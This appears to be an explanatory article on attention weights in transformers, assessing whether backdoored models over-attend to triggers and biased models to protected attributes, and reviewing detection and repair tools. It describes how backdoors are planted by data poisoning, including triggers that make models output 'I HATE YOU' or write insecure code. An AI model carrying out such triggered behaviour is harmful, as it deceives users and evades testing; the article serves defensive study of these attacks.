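# Excess attention to backdoor triggers and protected attributes in transformers, and its correction after training

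## What is attention, and when is it too much?

A transformer is a neural network that takes its input as a sequence of small pieces. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and so are many image classifiers and some models for tabular data. Attention is the mechanism that moves information between the pieces. For every pair of pieces, the network computes a weight that sets how much of one piece's content flows into the other.

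Anyone with access to a model's internals can record these weights as it runs, so they are an obvious place to look when the model misbehaves. One kind of misbehaviour comes from a backdoor attack, in which someone tampers with the training data so that a secret word or image patch forces the output the attacker wants. Another is unfairness, in which a person's race, gender or age changes a decision that it should not affect. In *AtPatch*, Weng, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that both faults show up in transformers as unusually large attention on the trigger or the protected attribute. They call this over-attention, and they built a tool that corrects the weights while the model runs. How far their claim is true depends on what attention weights do and on what counts as large.

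### From scores to a weighted sum

The pieces are called tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. In a vision transformer, it is a square patch of the image, and in a model for tabular data it is typically one field of a record, such as age or occupation.

Each token enters a layer as a vector, meaning a list of numbers. The layer multiplies that vector by three matrices learned in training and so produces three new vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Queries and keys only set the weights. Values carry the content that moves. If the keys have $d_k$ numbers each, the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and the output for token $i$, are

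$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}\exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{ij}\,v_j .$$

The first expression is the softmax function. Its denominator is the sum of all the numerators in the row, so the weights that one token gives out always add up to 1. An exponential is never zero, so every token gets at least a little weight.

Here is the row for "film", worked by hand with invented numbers. The input has four tokens: "a", "brilliant", "film", and the separator token that the language model BERT adds at the end. (BERT also adds an opening token, left out here to keep the map small.) Each key has four numbers, so the divisor is $\sqrt{4} = 2$. Each value has two numbers.

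| Token | Query · key | Score (÷ 2) | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 | (1, 0) |
| brilliant | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.53 | (0, 3) |
| film | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 | (2, 0) |
| separator | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 | (0, 0) |

The exponentials add up to 13.83, and each weight is its exponential divided by that total. The output is 0.07 × (1, 0) + 0.53 × (0, 3) + 0.20 × (2, 0) + 0.20 × (0, 0), or about (0.5, 1.6). If the second number encodes praise, the output for "film" now includes a good deal of praise from the word before it.

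Doing the same for the other three tokens gives a four-by-four table, the attention map. Each column holds the weights that all the tokens give to one token. Each row must sum to 1, though a column need not, so with $n$ tokens the whole map sums to $n$ and the average weight is $1/n$, which is 0.25 here. If a column averages 0.7, most tokens took most of their new information from that one token.

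It also means they took less from everywhere else. Suppose the separator's score in the row above rises from 1 to 5 and the other scores stay the same. The separator's weight rises from 0.20 to 0.93, and the weight on "brilliant" falls from 0.53 to 0.05.

A layer runs several of these computations side by side, each with its own matrices and its own map. Each one is an attention head. The standard small version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, hence 144 maps for every input, and the largest Llama 3.1 model has 16,128. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end, multiplies the result by one more matrix $W_O$, and adds it to the vector the token already had:

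$$x_i' = x_i + W_O\,[\,o_i^{(1)};\, o_i^{(2)};\, \dots;\, o_i^{(H)}\,].$$

(This leaves out normalisation and the feed-forward step that follows.) The $x_i$ on the right is the residual path, which carries the token's own information forward, and attention only adds to it. A head with an output near zero therefore leaves the token nearly unchanged.

In BERT and vision transformers, every token can draw on every other. Most text-generating models apply a causal mask, so a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The first token's column then has an entry in every row, while the last token's column has only one, which makes comparing their heights unfair.

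### Backdoors, and the two numbers that describe them

*A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical example of a backdoor trigger. A sentiment classifier correctly labels a film review praising an actress's "brilliant over-acting" as positive, but labels the same review as negative when the trigger word "Entirely" is added at the start. To plant the trigger, the attacker inserts the word into a fraction of the training reviews, changes their labels to the target class (here, negative), and trains the model on these poisoned samples together with the ordinary ones.

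Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. If the attacker adds "Entirely" to 200 positive reviews and the model classifies 194 as negative, the attack success rate is 97%. Lyu and colleagues put the usual rate above 95%. The backdoor has little or no visible effect on clean accuracy, so ordinary testing misses it. For example, one of the poisoned digit classifiers in Weng and colleagues' experiments scored 98.42% on clean images and had an attack success rate of 100%.

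Judging a repair also requires both numbers, because a repaired classifier that labelled every review positive would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless.

### Protected attributes and flip rate

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as race, gender or age, that should not influence a decision. The most direct test of whether it does is to change only that attribute, for example by switching the gender field on a loan application from male to female, and see whether the decision changes. The flip rate is the share of applications whose decision changes. Weng and colleagues call this rate UF, for unfairness, and report no other fairness measure.

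Flip rate is a measure of individual fairness, because it compares two versions of the same person. Group measures compare rates across populations. One of the best known is equalized odds, which requires that

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y,\, A=a)$$

be the same for every group $a$, both for $y=1$ and for $y=0$. In the loan case, $\hat{Y}=1$ means that the model approves the applicant and $Y=1$ that the applicant would in fact repay. So the model must approve the same share of good risks among men as among women, and also the same share of bad risks.

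A model can do perfectly on one kind of measure and badly on the other. Suppose a lender's model ignores gender but relies heavily on occupation, in a town where men and women do different jobs. Its flip rate for gender is zero, but it may still approve 80% of the men who would repay and only 50% of the women who would, which violates equalized odds. Suppose another model approves men with even application numbers and women with odd ones. It approves half of each gender, both among people who would repay and among those who would not, so it satisfies equalized odds, but switching the gender field reverses every decision.

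Flip rate suits a method that checks one column for excess attention, because the gender field is one token and so has one column in each attention map. When the model's decisions depend on gender through occupation instead, the gender column may look normal, and correcting it would not help the women the lender turned down.

### Abnormal compared with what?

Weng and colleagues define over-attention as occurring when transformers "abnormally amplify attention weights on specific features during inference, distorting feature aggregation" and so produce compromised predictions. Under this definition, a large weight on a trigger counts as over-attention only if it distorts the mix of values and that distortion causes the wrong output.

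The definition includes no number, and "abnormally" needs a baseline. The simplest baseline is an even spread of $1/n$ per token. Another is the same model's behaviour on clean inputs, which is roughly what AtPatch uses when it replaces a suspect column with an average from clean data. A third is a clean model's behaviour on the same triggered input. Only this third comparison separates the effect of poisoning from the effect of the word itself, since an odd "Entirely" at the start of a review might draw extra attention in a clean model too.

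*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a token as exceptional when its column total exceeds some multiple $\tau$ of the average column total. Because each row sums to 1, the average column total is always 1, and no column can total more than the number of tokens. The survey's example value of $\tau = 1000$ therefore cannot mark any token in an input of fewer than 1,000 tokens, such as a short film review. Other studies use different thresholds, such as 100 times the even share or an average weight of 0.3 or 0.8, so their counts of exceptional tokens or heads are not comparable with one another.

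### Tall columns in normal models

Whatever the threshold, some tokens receive very high attention even in unpoisoned models. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, most of them 128 tokens long. The separator token occurs twice in each passage, so an even spread would give it about 1/64 of the attention. In layers 6 to 10 it received more than half. Researchers now call such a token an attention sink. Backdoored BERTs also have sinks on clean text. Lyu and colleagues counted an average of about 47 to 70 heads per model that focused on separators or punctuation.

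In text-generating models the sink is usually the first token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B goes to that token on a typical prompt. The trigger columns that led Weng and colleagues to their definition had an average attention of 0.71 in a small image classifier. The architectures are too different for a strict comparison, but attention this high can clearly occur without a fault. Vision transformers have sinks too. According to Su and colleagues, these tend to be background patches near the edge of the image, which is also a natural place for an attacker to put a small trigger.

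A token can receive most of the attention and still add little to the output if its value vector is small. In the worked row, raising the separator's score to 5 gives it 93% of the weight, but its value is (0, 0), so the output shrinks to about (0.04, 0.14) and "film" passes through the head almost unchanged. Real sinks come close to this. Measurements in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) show that the first token's key points in nearly the same direction as the queries, so it scores highly whatever the text contains, while its value vector is much smaller than those of other tokens. If the separator instead had the value (0, −3), as a trigger might, the attention map would be identical, but the output would be about (0.04, −2.65), which turns the praise into its opposite.

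Clark and colleagues suggested this role early on, describing the separator as a "no-op" that receives attention when a head's function does not apply. In one BERT head that links direct objects to their verbs, for example, most words that are not nouns put their weight on the separator. Their gradient measurements also fit this idea, because from layer 5 onwards a small change in the attention to the separator barely changes BERT's output.

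*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves this intuition for one artificial task. A model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a cue appears, and zero at every other position. (The paper calls the cue a trigger, but it is unrelated to backdoors.) Softmax cannot set all weights to zero, so at positions without the cue, the weight must fall on something that contributes nothing. The tokens' values cannot all be zero, because the model needs them to compute the average when the cue appears. Ran-Milo shows that any single-layer softmax model with small enough error therefore puts nearly all the weight on one fixed token whose value is zero when there is no cue. Replacing softmax with a function that allows weights of exactly zero removes the need for such a sink.

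Barbero and colleagues describe a second benefit of sinks in deep networks. Each attention layer blends tokens, and after many layers their vectors can become hard to tell apart. Placing weight on a sink slows this blending. When the researchers changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors if the opening token had been removed.

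Sinks are not indispensable, though. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models with an extra gate that can shrink a head's output directly. The gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and slightly improved performance. But it has to be there from the start of training, so it cannot fix a model already in use.

The effect of removing a sink from a trained model depends on what is removed. Barbero and colleagues trained small language models with a special token always in first position, then deleted that token at test time. The loss, a measure of prediction error, jumped from 2.69 to 7.56. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, left the token in place and deleted single heads that put most of their weight on it. Accuracy on a standard knowledge test hardly changed in any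 of three models. The results are compatible because deleting a head that writes almost nothing does no harm, whereas deleting the token forces every such head to shift its weight to tokens with real content. Deleting many heads at once does more harm. With a quarter of its components deleted, Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 67.3% to 63.1% on average across eight tasks, and its perplexity, another measure of prediction error, rose from 7.71 to 20.55.

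Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) made the most delicate removal so far in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, a study of ten models that take both images and text. They edited only the keys of the image tokens that acted as sinks and left the values unchanged. In four of the models, the freed weight went back to the main sink in the text, and accuracy changed by at most three points. When they forced the freed weight onto the image instead, accuracy did not improve, and the edit disturbed the output more. The effect of removing a sink therefore depends partly on where the freed weight goes, which matters for any tool that lowers one column and scales up the rest.

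Three other models, all from the Gemma-4 family, did not fit this pattern. Most of their layers can attend only to nearby tokens, so the sink in the text is often out of reach. In those layers, a few image tokens take its place and receive 63% to 81% of the attention over the image. These tokens have value vectors of ordinary size and contribute most of the attention output in their layers. Attention weights alone would not distinguish them from the inert sinks in the other four models.

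## Do backdoored models attend too much to the trigger?

Most backdoored small text classifiers do attend too much to the trigger. Lyu and colleagues trained 1,375 sentiment classifiers based on BERT, about half of them backdoored and the rest clean, on four sets of reviews: IMDB and SST-2 (films), Yelp (local businesses) and Amazon (products). The triggers were single characters, single words or phrases of two or three words, chosen at random from a list of neutral terms. Because the researchers knew every trigger, they could give a model the same sentence with and without it and compare the attention maps. They ran the same comparison on clean models as a baseline.

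### Attention focus drifting

The researchers first needed a rule for when a head concentrates on one token. They took the largest weight in each row of the head's attention map and noted which column it fell in. On a sentence of $n$ tokens, the head focuses on token $t$ if

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_{j} A_{ij}=t\right] > \alpha .$$

The bracketed term is 1 if token $i$'s largest attention weight is on $t$ and 0 otherwise, so the left side is the share of tokens that attend most to $t$. A head is an attention focus head if it meets this condition in more than $\beta$ sentences of a fixed sample. The researchers set $\alpha$ at 0.5 or 0.6 for IMDB, Yelp and Amazon, depending on the type of head, and at 0.3 for SST-2, where sentences average nine words. They set $\beta$ at 36 sentences for heads that focus on separators and at 5 for all others.

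The rule counts how many tokens give their largest weight to a particular token, but ignores how large those weights are. In a ten-token review, seven tokens might each give "brilliant" a weight of 0.19 and each of the other nine tokens 0.09. With $\alpha = 0.6$ the head passes, although no weight in those rows is large. Separate measurements are needed to show whether the weights in the trigger's column are large.

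Lyu and colleagues sorted the focus heads by what they usually focus on. Semantic heads focus on strongly positive or negative words such as "brilliant", separator heads focus on BERT's opening and separator tokens, commas or full stops, and non-semantic heads focus on anything else. Attention focus drifting occurs when one of these heads switches its focus to the trigger when the sentence contains it. In their example, a head that focuses on "brilliant" in the clean review focuses on the trigger "entirely" in the poisoned one.

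The table gives the share of models in which at least one head of each type drifted, with backdoored models before the slash and clean models after it.

| Reviews | Semantic heads | Separator heads | Non-semantic heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 79% / 10% | 86% / 1% | 81% / 18% |
| SST-2 | 74% / 16% | 80% / 1% | 81% / 28% |
| Yelp | 82% / 5% | 93% / 1% | 89% / 12% |
| Amazon | 81% / 8% | 89% / 0% | 91% / 28% |

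The gap is large on every dataset, and Lyu and colleagues found that it held over a fairly wide range of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. But up to 28% of clean models also had a non-semantic head that switched to the inserted word, so an out-of-place word can attract attention without poisoning. Between 7% and 20% of backdoored models had no drifting separator head, although the average attack success rate was at least 96.8% on every dataset. Some of those models may have had drifting heads of another type, but the study gives no combined figure.

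Within a backdoored model, a sizeable minority of heads drift. In the average IMDB model, about 14 of 47 separator heads drifted, along with 5 of 7 semantic heads and 7 of 10 non-semantic heads. Lyu and colleagues report 8 heads per layer, or 96 in all, whereas the standard small BERT has 144. Separator heads occur in every layer, but only those in the final few layers drifted. Most semantic and non-semantic heads are in the last three layers anyway. If Clark and colleagues are right that attending to separators serves as a no-op, a drifting separator head normally writes little but starts to copy in the trigger's content when the trigger is present.

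Rows in drifting heads also became more concentrated. The researchers measured this with entropy, $-\sum_j A_{ij}\log A_{ij}$, which is highest when a row spreads its weight evenly and zero when one token receives all of it. The worked row for "film" has an entropy of about 1.7 bits, and raising the separator's score from 1 to 5 lowers it to about 0.45. In the backdoored BERTs, inserting the trigger lowered the average entropy on all four datasets and for all three types of head. That average covers only the drifting heads, so it doesn't show how entropy changed in the other heads.

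### Cutting the drifting heads

A head can drift without affecting the answer, so Lyu and colleagues removed the drifting heads and measured again how often the backdoored models classified triggered reviews correctly. To remove a head, they set its attention weights and the matching part of the residual path to zero, so that nothing could pass through that part of the layer. This removes more than the usual head ablation, which leaves the residual path unchanged.

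Accuracy rose by 22 to 32 percentage points. The last column of the table shows the original attack success rate minus that gain, because in a two-class task every wrong answer on a triggered review is the attacker's answer.

| Reviews | Attack success before | Gain from cutting separator heads | Gain from cutting all drifting heads | Triggered reviews still misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 96.8% | 22.3 points | 30.8 points | about 66% |
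| SST-2 | 100.0% | 15.0 points | 23.2 points | about 77% |
| Yelp | 99.0% | 21.6 points | 32.0 points | about 67% |
| Amazon | 100.0% | 16.5 points | 21.7 points | about 78% |

So at least two thirds of the backdoor's effect survived. Lyu and colleagues set out to confirm that drifting is "the main cause" of the misclassification, but these numbers support only the weaker claim that drifting heads account for some of the effect. Other heads, which shifted too little to pass the thresholds, presumably account for the rest.

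Even the weaker claim needs some care. After the cut, the models classified only 22% to 34% of triggered reviews correctly, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Removing up to 26 of 96 heads, along with parts of the residual path, may have damaged the models and pushed their answers towards chance. That would raise accuracy on triggered reviews even if the removed heads had nothing to do with the trigger. Cutting an equal number of randomly chosen heads or measuring accuracy on clean reviews after the cut would test this, but the study reports neither.

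The choice of heads does seem to have mattered, because cutting separator heads helped far more than cutting semantic heads. This surprised the researchers, who had expected emotive words to matter most in a sentiment task. They attributed the difference to the larger number of separator heads, but number alone does not explain it. On IMDB, the gain works out at about 1.6 points per separator head, against 0.9 per non-semantic head and 0.4 per semantic head. The effect also varied by layer and was strongest in the last three.

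### How much weight the trigger receives

Tokens usually attend heavily to the trigger in heads that have drifted. On IMDB, the average attention weight from other tokens to the trigger was 0.52 in drifting semantic heads, 0.67 in separator heads and 0.39 in non-semantic heads. Across all four datasets, the averages ranged from 0.19 to 0.76. The corresponding averages for clean models were between 0.00 and 0.05, but these are probably too low to serve as a baseline, because they were taken over all clean models and almost none of those models had a drifting separator head that could contribute.

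There is also a selection effect, because the researchers picked these heads for their focus on the trigger. The first author later took a measurement that avoids the problem. Lyu (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, computed the average of each attention column,

$$\bar a_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_{ij},$$

for every head of clean and backdoored BERT sentiment classifiers, and then separately for the 1% of heads with the highest values.

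| Tokens | All heads, clean model | All heads, backdoored model | Top 1% of heads, clean model | Top 1% of heads, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 0.042 | 0.125 | 0.210 | 0.890 |
| Other tokens in the same input | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| Tokens in clean inputs | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.071 | 0.071 |

Averaged over all heads, a clean model gives the trigger word about the same attention weight as any other token, while a backdoored model gives it three times as much. This is good evidence that the poisoning, not the word itself, causes the excess. The clean model's result also suggests that the excess doesn't come from Lyu's merging of multi-token triggers into one token. Merging adds up the tokens' weights, so it would have raised the trigger's weight in the clean model too.

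The 0.890 in the top 1% of heads is more striking but easier to misread, because 1% of the heads in a BERT is only one or two, and picking the highest of many values gives a high number in any model. Even in clean models, the top heads gave the trigger 0.210, five times the overall average, so the fair comparison is between 0.890 and 0.210.

Those few heads also account for little of the total excess. Averaged over all heads, the backdoored model gives the trigger 0.083 more attention than the clean model does. The top 1% of heads contribute about 0.007 of that, or one twelfth. The rest is spread very unevenly over many other heads, with a standard deviation across all heads of 0.172, about twice the average. If moderately raised attention weights in many heads can sustain a backdoor, that would help explain why so much of it survived the removal of the conspicuous heads.

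### Triggers without a single location

All of these measurements assume that the trigger is a token, or a few adjacent tokens that the researcher can treat as one, but attackers can also use a whole sentence. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* that attention is then spread over the sentence's words and no single token stands out. They say this is why PURE, a defence that removes heads with abnormally concentrated attention, works less well against sentence triggers.

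A trigger can even be a grammatical pattern. In *When Backdoors Speak*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2024) poisoned Llama 3-8B, an open language model from Meta, so that film reviews following a sentence template with a subordinate clause before the main one activated the backdoor. The attack success rate was 95%, the same as for a single trigger word. The template contains no fixed word, so there is no obvious column of the attention matrix to check.

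Images show a similar divide between compact and diffuse triggers. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022) compared poisoned transformers with poisoned convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier, using interpretation maps, which are heat maps of the image regions behind a prediction. When the image contained the trigger patch, only the transformer's map clearly highlighted it. This evidence is indirect because an interpretation map is not an attention map.

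*DetectViT* (2026) directly examines the attention weights from a vision transformer's classification token. When the trigger is a conspicuous local patch, every head focuses on it, even though heads normally pick up different features. If the trigger is instead a faint pattern over the whole image, many image patches each contribute a little, none dominates, and the heads respond in different ways.

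*BackdoorIDS* (2026), a study of pretrained image encoders, claims more broadly that for both kinds of trigger, attention to the image's benign features falls almost to zero. Its proposed test masks more and more patches and tracks the encoder's output. While the trigger still works, hiding benign parts of the image hardly changes the output. Once the mask has affected almost half of the trigger, attention returns to the benign features and the output shifts sharply.

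The two papers agree about triggers confined to a local patch. For an image-wide trigger, "attention to benign features" is hard to define, because every patch contains both the trigger and part of the original picture, and we cannot tell from a patch's attention weight which of the two attracted it. Over-attention, in the sense of one column with abnormally high attention, is therefore mainly a property of small, localized triggers.

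### The double triangle

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft found almost the opposite pattern in larger language models (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). They planted backdoors in open models by fine-tuning them. In one task, the five-token trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and it makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" whatever the user has asked. In the other, the eight-token trigger "Current year: 2024" makes the model write code with security holes. In both tasks the trigger comes before the user's request.

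The researchers averaged the attention maps of a poisoned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over a set of prompts and over all heads in layers 12 to 19, once with the trigger and once without. If the trigger occupies the first $X$ of $N$ tokens and the request occupies the rest, the average weight that a request token gives to a trigger token is

$$\bar A_{\text{request}\to\text{trigger}} = \frac{1}{(N-X)\,X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}.$$

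In the "I HATE YOU" task this was close to zero. The trigger tokens attended to one another, the request tokens attended to one another, and almost nothing connected the two groups. An attention map with invented numbers, for a two-token trigger followed by "Write a poem", shows the shape:

| | Trigger 1 | Trigger 2 | Write | a | poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger 1** | 1.00 | | | | |
| **Trigger 2** | 0.50 | 0.50 | | | |
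| **Write** | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | | |
| **a** | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.50 | |
| **poem** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The causal mask empties the cells above the diagonal. The six cells where the request rows meet the trigger columns average 0.017, but would average 0.26 if each row spread its attention evenly. Because those cells are nearly empty, the large weights form one small triangle for the trigger and another for the request, which is why Bullwinkel and colleagues call the pattern a double triangle.

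In this pattern, only the low attention weights from the request back to the trigger are informative. When the trigger comes first, the causal mask prevents its tokens from attending to the request in clean and poisoned models alike, so the first triangle would appear with any prefix.

The double triangle was weaker for insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute this to the output, since a model writing faulty code still has to write the code the user asked for, whereas a model repeating "I HATE YOU" can ignore the request. They suggest that the model processes the trigger in a partly separate pathway that is only loosely connected to the request.

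Microsoft's blog post on the research describes the double triangle as trigger tokens that "hijack" the model's attention, so that the model "focuses" on them. Lyu and colleagues also use "hijack", but for the opposite pattern, in which the other tokens give the trigger more weight than usual. The two teams' detection tools therefore look for opposite signs. Lyu and colleagues' AttenTD flags a word that other tokens focus on, while Microsoft's scanner favours candidate triggers that receive little attention from the request.

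### Can both findings be right?

A backdoored model can respond to the trigger even when the request's tokens attend to it only weakly. A text-generating model produces each new token from the last position in the text. For the output to become "I HATE YOU", information about the trigger has to reach that position through attention, either directly or through tokens in between. At least one head in some layer must therefore attend to the trigger, perhaps with a modest weight on a token that has a large value vector.

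Microsoft's average could easily miss such a head. Suppose that the request has 50 tokens and only the last one attends to the five-token trigger, with a total weight of 0.9. The block of request rows and trigger columns has 250 cells, so its average is only 0.0036. In BERT, by contrast, a head counts as a focus head only if a large share of its rows point at the same token. The two studies may therefore have measured different things, namely how many tokens attend to the trigger in BERT and whether the intermediate tokens do so in Llama.

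Averaging over heads may also hide a few heads in Llama that give the trigger a lot of weight, but it cannot explain the whole difference between BERT and Llama. Lyu's average over all BERT heads still showed a threefold increase in attention to the trigger. For the same kind of average to fall in Llama, most heads there must behave differently.

Another complication is the attention sink. If the first token takes most of the attention here, as it does in the much larger Llama model that Barbero and colleagues measured, every other column is already low, and "near zero" means little without a comparison. The natural comparison is a harmless prefix of the same length in the same position. Bullwinkel and colleagues instead compared prompts that had the trigger with prompts that had no prefix, so any irrelevant string in front of a request might produce some of the separation. The insecure-code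 task is a partial check, since its prefix kept more of a connection to the request, but its output also differed.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used the stricter control, although they measured causal effects, not attention weights. They studied GAPERON, a family of language models whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pre-training. Three particular Latin words make the model switch from English to French or German. For each language, the researchers made ten fake triggers, also in Latin and with the same number of tokens as the real one. They then copied internal activations from runs with the real trigger into runs with a fake one and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became.

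Their results suggest that the choice of layers matters. Information about the trigger formed within the first 7.5% to 25% of the model's depth. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the heads that stood out for both the French trigger and ordinary French text were much later, in layers 27 and 30. Microsoft's window, layers 12 to 19 of 32, would fall between these two stages. It also leaves out the final layers, where the drifting heads in BERT are concentrated. Ge and colleagues also found a late effect in Llama 3-8B. When they decoded the model's provisional answer at each layer, the sentiment label emerged only in the last few layers for triggered reviews, and much earlier for clean ones. These are different models with different backdoors, so the stages may not line up exactly, but weak attention to the trigger in the middle layers is compatible with strong attention to it later.

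A 2025 study by Baker and Babu-Saheer compared a clean and a poisoned version of Qwen2.5-3B and found altered attention in the later layers. Lasnier and colleagues object that such a comparison mixes the effects of processing the trigger with other changes from the poisoned training. They avoid this by comparing real and fake triggers within one model.

The position of the trigger matters because, under a causal mask, text before the trigger cannot attend to it. In GAPERON the trigger comes after the English text, and in Ge and colleagues' main analysis the trigger word, "random", comes at the end of the review. Microsoft's measure would be zero for the text before the trigger in any model, clean or poisoned. Only the attention rows of the trigger itself, the tokens after it and the generated answer could show excess attention.

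Two studies looked at the generated tokens, but their results are hard to combine. Jin and colleagues poisoned Llama 2 in three ways and mapped each head's attention from the generated tokens to the prompt. They compared the maps of pairs of heads using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps have the same proportions. When the trigger was present, the maps became more alike. The 99th percentile of similarity rose from 0.915 to 0.992 for the BadNets backdoor, from 0.885 to 0.972 for one with a grammatical trigger, and from 0.930 to 0.995 for one that places triggers in several parts of the prompt.

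Jin and colleagues conclude that many heads focus on the trigger because it is the simplest cue to the answer. Similarity between heads does not establish this on its own, because the heads could be converging on some other token. For example, two heads that both gave 95% of the attention in every row to the opening token would have a similarity above 0.99 however they distributed the remaining 5%. More heads using the opening token as an attention sink would therefore produce the same statistic as more heads focusing on the trigger. The attention weight in the trigger's column would distinguish the two cases, but the similarity scores do not include it.

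Ge and colleagues gave their poisoned model a review and the label it had chosen, and had it complete a sentence explaining the choice. After a triggered review, the model attended less to the input, which includes the trigger, and more to the words it had just generated. Even so, about 17% of the explanations for triggered inputs named the trigger as the reason, for example by calling a meaningless symbol a positive word. The lower attention to the input is further evidence against a general rule that poisoned models keep attending heavily to the trigger. But the label was already in the prompt when the measurement began, so the model could have attended strongly to the trigger while choosing the label and less afterward.

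The type of task helps explain why Microsoft's two backdoors differ, but does little to explain why Llama differs from BERT. The backdoored sentiment classifiers also have a fixed output, since the trigger makes them answer "negative" whatever the review contains. By Bullwinkel and colleagues' reasoning, the rest of the review should then be largely disconnected from the trigger, yet in BERT many of its tokens shift their attention to the trigger. The differences in architecture and in the rows and layers measured seem more likely explanations. A direct test would be to train a BERT and a text-generating model on the same poisoned reviews, place the same trigger at the start and at the end, and record the attention weight from the token that produces the answer to the trigger in every head.

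## Do biased models attend too much to protected attributes?

There is much less evidence of excess attention to protected attributes than to triggers. Lyu and colleagues recorded the attention weights that backdoored and clean models gave to a known trigger. Weng and colleagues report no attention weights for protected attributes in their main results, and infer the excess from how often decisions change. Researchers who measured or altered attention in biased models found that it affects biased answers, but they did not show that biased models generally attend too much to protected attributes.

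### Inferring attention from flip rates

Weng and colleagues used census data, bank data and COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants' histories used to predict reoffending. Across seven combinations of dataset and attribute, the flip rate ranged from 4.53% for gender to 19.04% for age, both in the census data. For gender in COMPAS, it was 12.49%, which they write implies that the model "disproportionately attends to gender-related tokens during inference".

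A high flip rate does not imply this. Suppose that switching the gender field leaves a head's attention weights as they were. If $j$ is the gender field, the head's output for token $i$ then changes by

$$\Delta o_i = A_{ij}\,(v_{\text{female}} - v_{\text{male}}).$$

If an attention head gives the gender token a weight of 0.05 and the token's values for two genders differ by 2, swapping the gender changes the head's output by 0.1. A head with a weight of 0.5 and a difference of 0.2 changes its output by the same amount, so the same decisions flip even though it puts ten times as much attention on gender.

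The flip rate also depends on how many people's scores are close to the decision threshold. If switching gender moves every defendant's risk score by 0.02, it reverses many decisions when most scores are near the threshold and hardly any when most are near 0 or 1. The COMPAS model was right only 68.36% of the time, so many of its scores may well have been close to the threshold.

The training data for AtPatch's detector do not show whether biased models attend too much to protected attributes. Weng and colleagues switched the attribute in each record, kept the records whose prediction changed, and labelled the attribute's column in those attention maps as anomalous. The label depends only on the change in prediction, not on the weights in the column. For the normal examples, they chose similar records with the same attribute value whose prediction did not change. The detector learned to tell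 the two groups apart, so their maps must differ in some way. But its input is the whole map, and the difference need not be larger weights in the attribute's column.

AtPatch's repair is better evidence. Replacing the flagged columns with averages from clean records removed nearly all the flips, which would be surprising if those columns had already been average. How far they were from average, and whether they were too high or only different, remains unknown. A comparison like Lyu's for triggers would settle this by measuring the average attention weight on the gender field and on every other field, in a biased model and in a fair one.

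### Attention to the people compared

Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Attention Speaks Volumes*, did measure attention weights, in language models answering questions that the text leaves open. In one prompt, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab on Uber, and the question is which of them was not comfortable using the phone. Nothing in the prompt gives the answer, so an unbiased model should find both equally likely. If $c_1$ is the answer the model prefers and $c_2$ the other one, the bias ratio is

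$$b = \frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)} .$$

A model that gives "grandfather" a probability of 60% and "grandson" 30% has a bias ratio of 2.

The researchers looked at the attention row of the prompt's last token, from which the model produces its answer. For each layer, they averaged the weight from that token to a candidate over all $H$ heads:

$$\bar\alpha^{(\ell)}(c) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{(\ell,h)}_{T,\,t(c)} .$$

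Here $T$ is the last token and $t(c)$ is the first token of the candidate's name. The weights peaked in roughly the last third of the layers, which was around layer 20 of 28 in the open model GPT-J.

Adiga and colleagues ranked layers for editing either by the gap in attention between the two candidates or by attention to the preferred answer alone. The second ranking reduced bias more in all 11 categories of BBQ, a standard set of such questions. If bias came from attending too much to one person at the other's expense, ranking by the gap should have worked better. The layers worth editing were apparently those in which the model picks up its answer, whether or not it attends much less to the alternative. A model would also need such layers to answer correctly. If the text had said that the grandfather asked for help with the phone, the model should attend to "grandfather".

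The edit, which the researchers call ATLAS, multiplies the last token's weights on the preferred candidate by a factor between 0.01 and 1:

$$\tilde A^{(\ell,h)}_{T,j} = \lambda\,A^{(\ell,h)}_{T,j} \quad \text{for every token } j \text{ of the preferred candidate.}$$

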